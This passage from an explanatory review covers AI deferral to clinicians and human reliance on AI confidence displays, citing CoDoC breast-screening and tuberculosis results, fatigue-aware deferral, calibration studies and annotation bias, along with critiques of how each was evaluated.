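CoDoC, an early medical system of this kind, learned from such records. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for diagnostic AI that hospitals cannot modify, and *Nature Medicine* published a later version of the paper in 2023. For each past case, CoDoC needs the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. It estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, smooths these estimates because cancers are rare in the data, and defers to the clinicians at the scores where they do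 better.

The main test used breast X-rays from 25,856 women in the UK, 414 of whom had cancer. In the UK, two readers normally examine each image, and a third may settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Cancers detected | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to give fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

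CoDoC reduced human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The paper reports 25% fewer false positives than with two readers, but the reduction calculated from the figures in its table is about a fifth.

Deferring to radiologists with CoDoC improved three of five commercial tuberculosis systems in a test on chest X-rays from Bangladesh, but not the two most accurate ones. Dvijotham and colleagues then fitted a much more flexible deferral rule directly to the test data, which should make it look better than any rule fitted without that data. Even this rule hardly improved the two systems, because their confidence scores contained almost no information about which cases radiologists would judge better.

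All of these results come from old records, so the clinicians did not know that an AI had passed them a case. Ruggieri and Pugnana knew of only one study of how people react when an AI defers to them, by Bondi and colleagues in 2022. It found that people can perform better if they know that the system has deferred but do not see its prediction.

### When reviewers are busy or tired

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) notes that limited expert capacity makes the cost of deferral vary with the situation. Suppose a supervisor rejects 26 of the 100 images that arrive each hour, and a reviewer can handle 20. The queue grows by six images an hour and reaches 48 after an eight-hour shift. If the delay raises the cost of a rejection from 5 to 20, the cost rule raises the threshold from 0.5% to 2%. The supervisor would then accept riskier outputs because the reviewer lacks time to check them, which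 is a reason to provide enough reviewers or a second, automatic fallback.

The reviewer's accuracy may also change during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when about 50 was typical. Earlier deferral methods assume constant human accuracy. Its method accounts for how many cases the person has already handled and keeps the share of deferred cases within set limits.

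In one of the simulated examples, the person's accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% after a short warm-up and then declines towards 70%. The new method was consistently more accurate than earlier ones when they deferred the same share of cases. But no real people took part, and the simulation used the same model of fatigue that the method assumes. The comparison therefore supports adapting to fatigue only if real reviewers tire in roughly this way.

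### Whether displayed confidence helps

A system can also show people its output with a confidence value and leave the decision to them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect advice and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice. *Appropriate reliance* means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. Someone who accepts every output of an accurate system will mostly be right, but is not relying on it appropriately.

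People often fail to notice that a displayed confidence value is wrong. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of the participants who worked with an overconfident AI recognised its overconfidence. The misuse rate was 41% in this group and 28% in the comparison group.

Feedback can correct this. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI was right, with its confidence as the only useful clue. The participants learned after each answer whether they had judged correctly:

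| The AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first ten trials | Correct judgements, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with confidence that was too high or too low as with the standard version. Reversed confidence was harder, and 44% of the participants in that group failed to learn the pattern.

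Operators of safety systems rarely have such good conditions for learning. The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, so each person saw about 25 errors. A component with a 1% error rate would produce that many only over about 2,500 outputs, and the operator might never find out about some of them.

Better calibration alone may not change what people do. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* reports two experiments. In one, 150 people decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of a rain forecast, and in the other, 175 people decided whether to approve loans. Recalibration cut the forecast's ECE from 0.089 to 0.008, but people's decisions followed the recalibrated probabilities no more closely than the original ones. Their trust ratings did not change significantly either.

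The study then adjusted the displayed probabilities for the way people tend to perceive them. According to *prospect theory*, a model from behavioural economics, people treat a probability p as if it were

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, the value used in the study, people treat 90% as about 79%, so the system displays 90% when the estimate is 79%. This adjustment brought decisions significantly closer to the predictions in both experiments. But the study measured agreement with the predictions, and people who follow a prediction more closely also follow its mistakes. The formula also implies that people would treat an error probability of 0.5% as about 2.3%, so they might reject outputs that the cost rule accepts.

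Reasons may help people more than a number alone. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with an AI and found that explanations pointing to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

Whether reliance counts as appropriate also depends on who decides the right answer. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI that displayed its confidence. Measured against the labels in the public image collection, the students' accuracy was 60.4% without the AI and 65.3% with it. A panel of radiologists then judged 23 of the images too ambiguous for a yes-or-no answer. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 77.8%.

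The experiment did not vary whether the AI showed its confidence, so it cannot isolate the effect of the display. It does show how errors in an answer key can distort a measure of reliance. The AI had learned from labels in the same public collection that served as the answer key, so the two could share mistakes. Students would then get credit for accepting a shared mistake and lose a point for correctly rejecting it.
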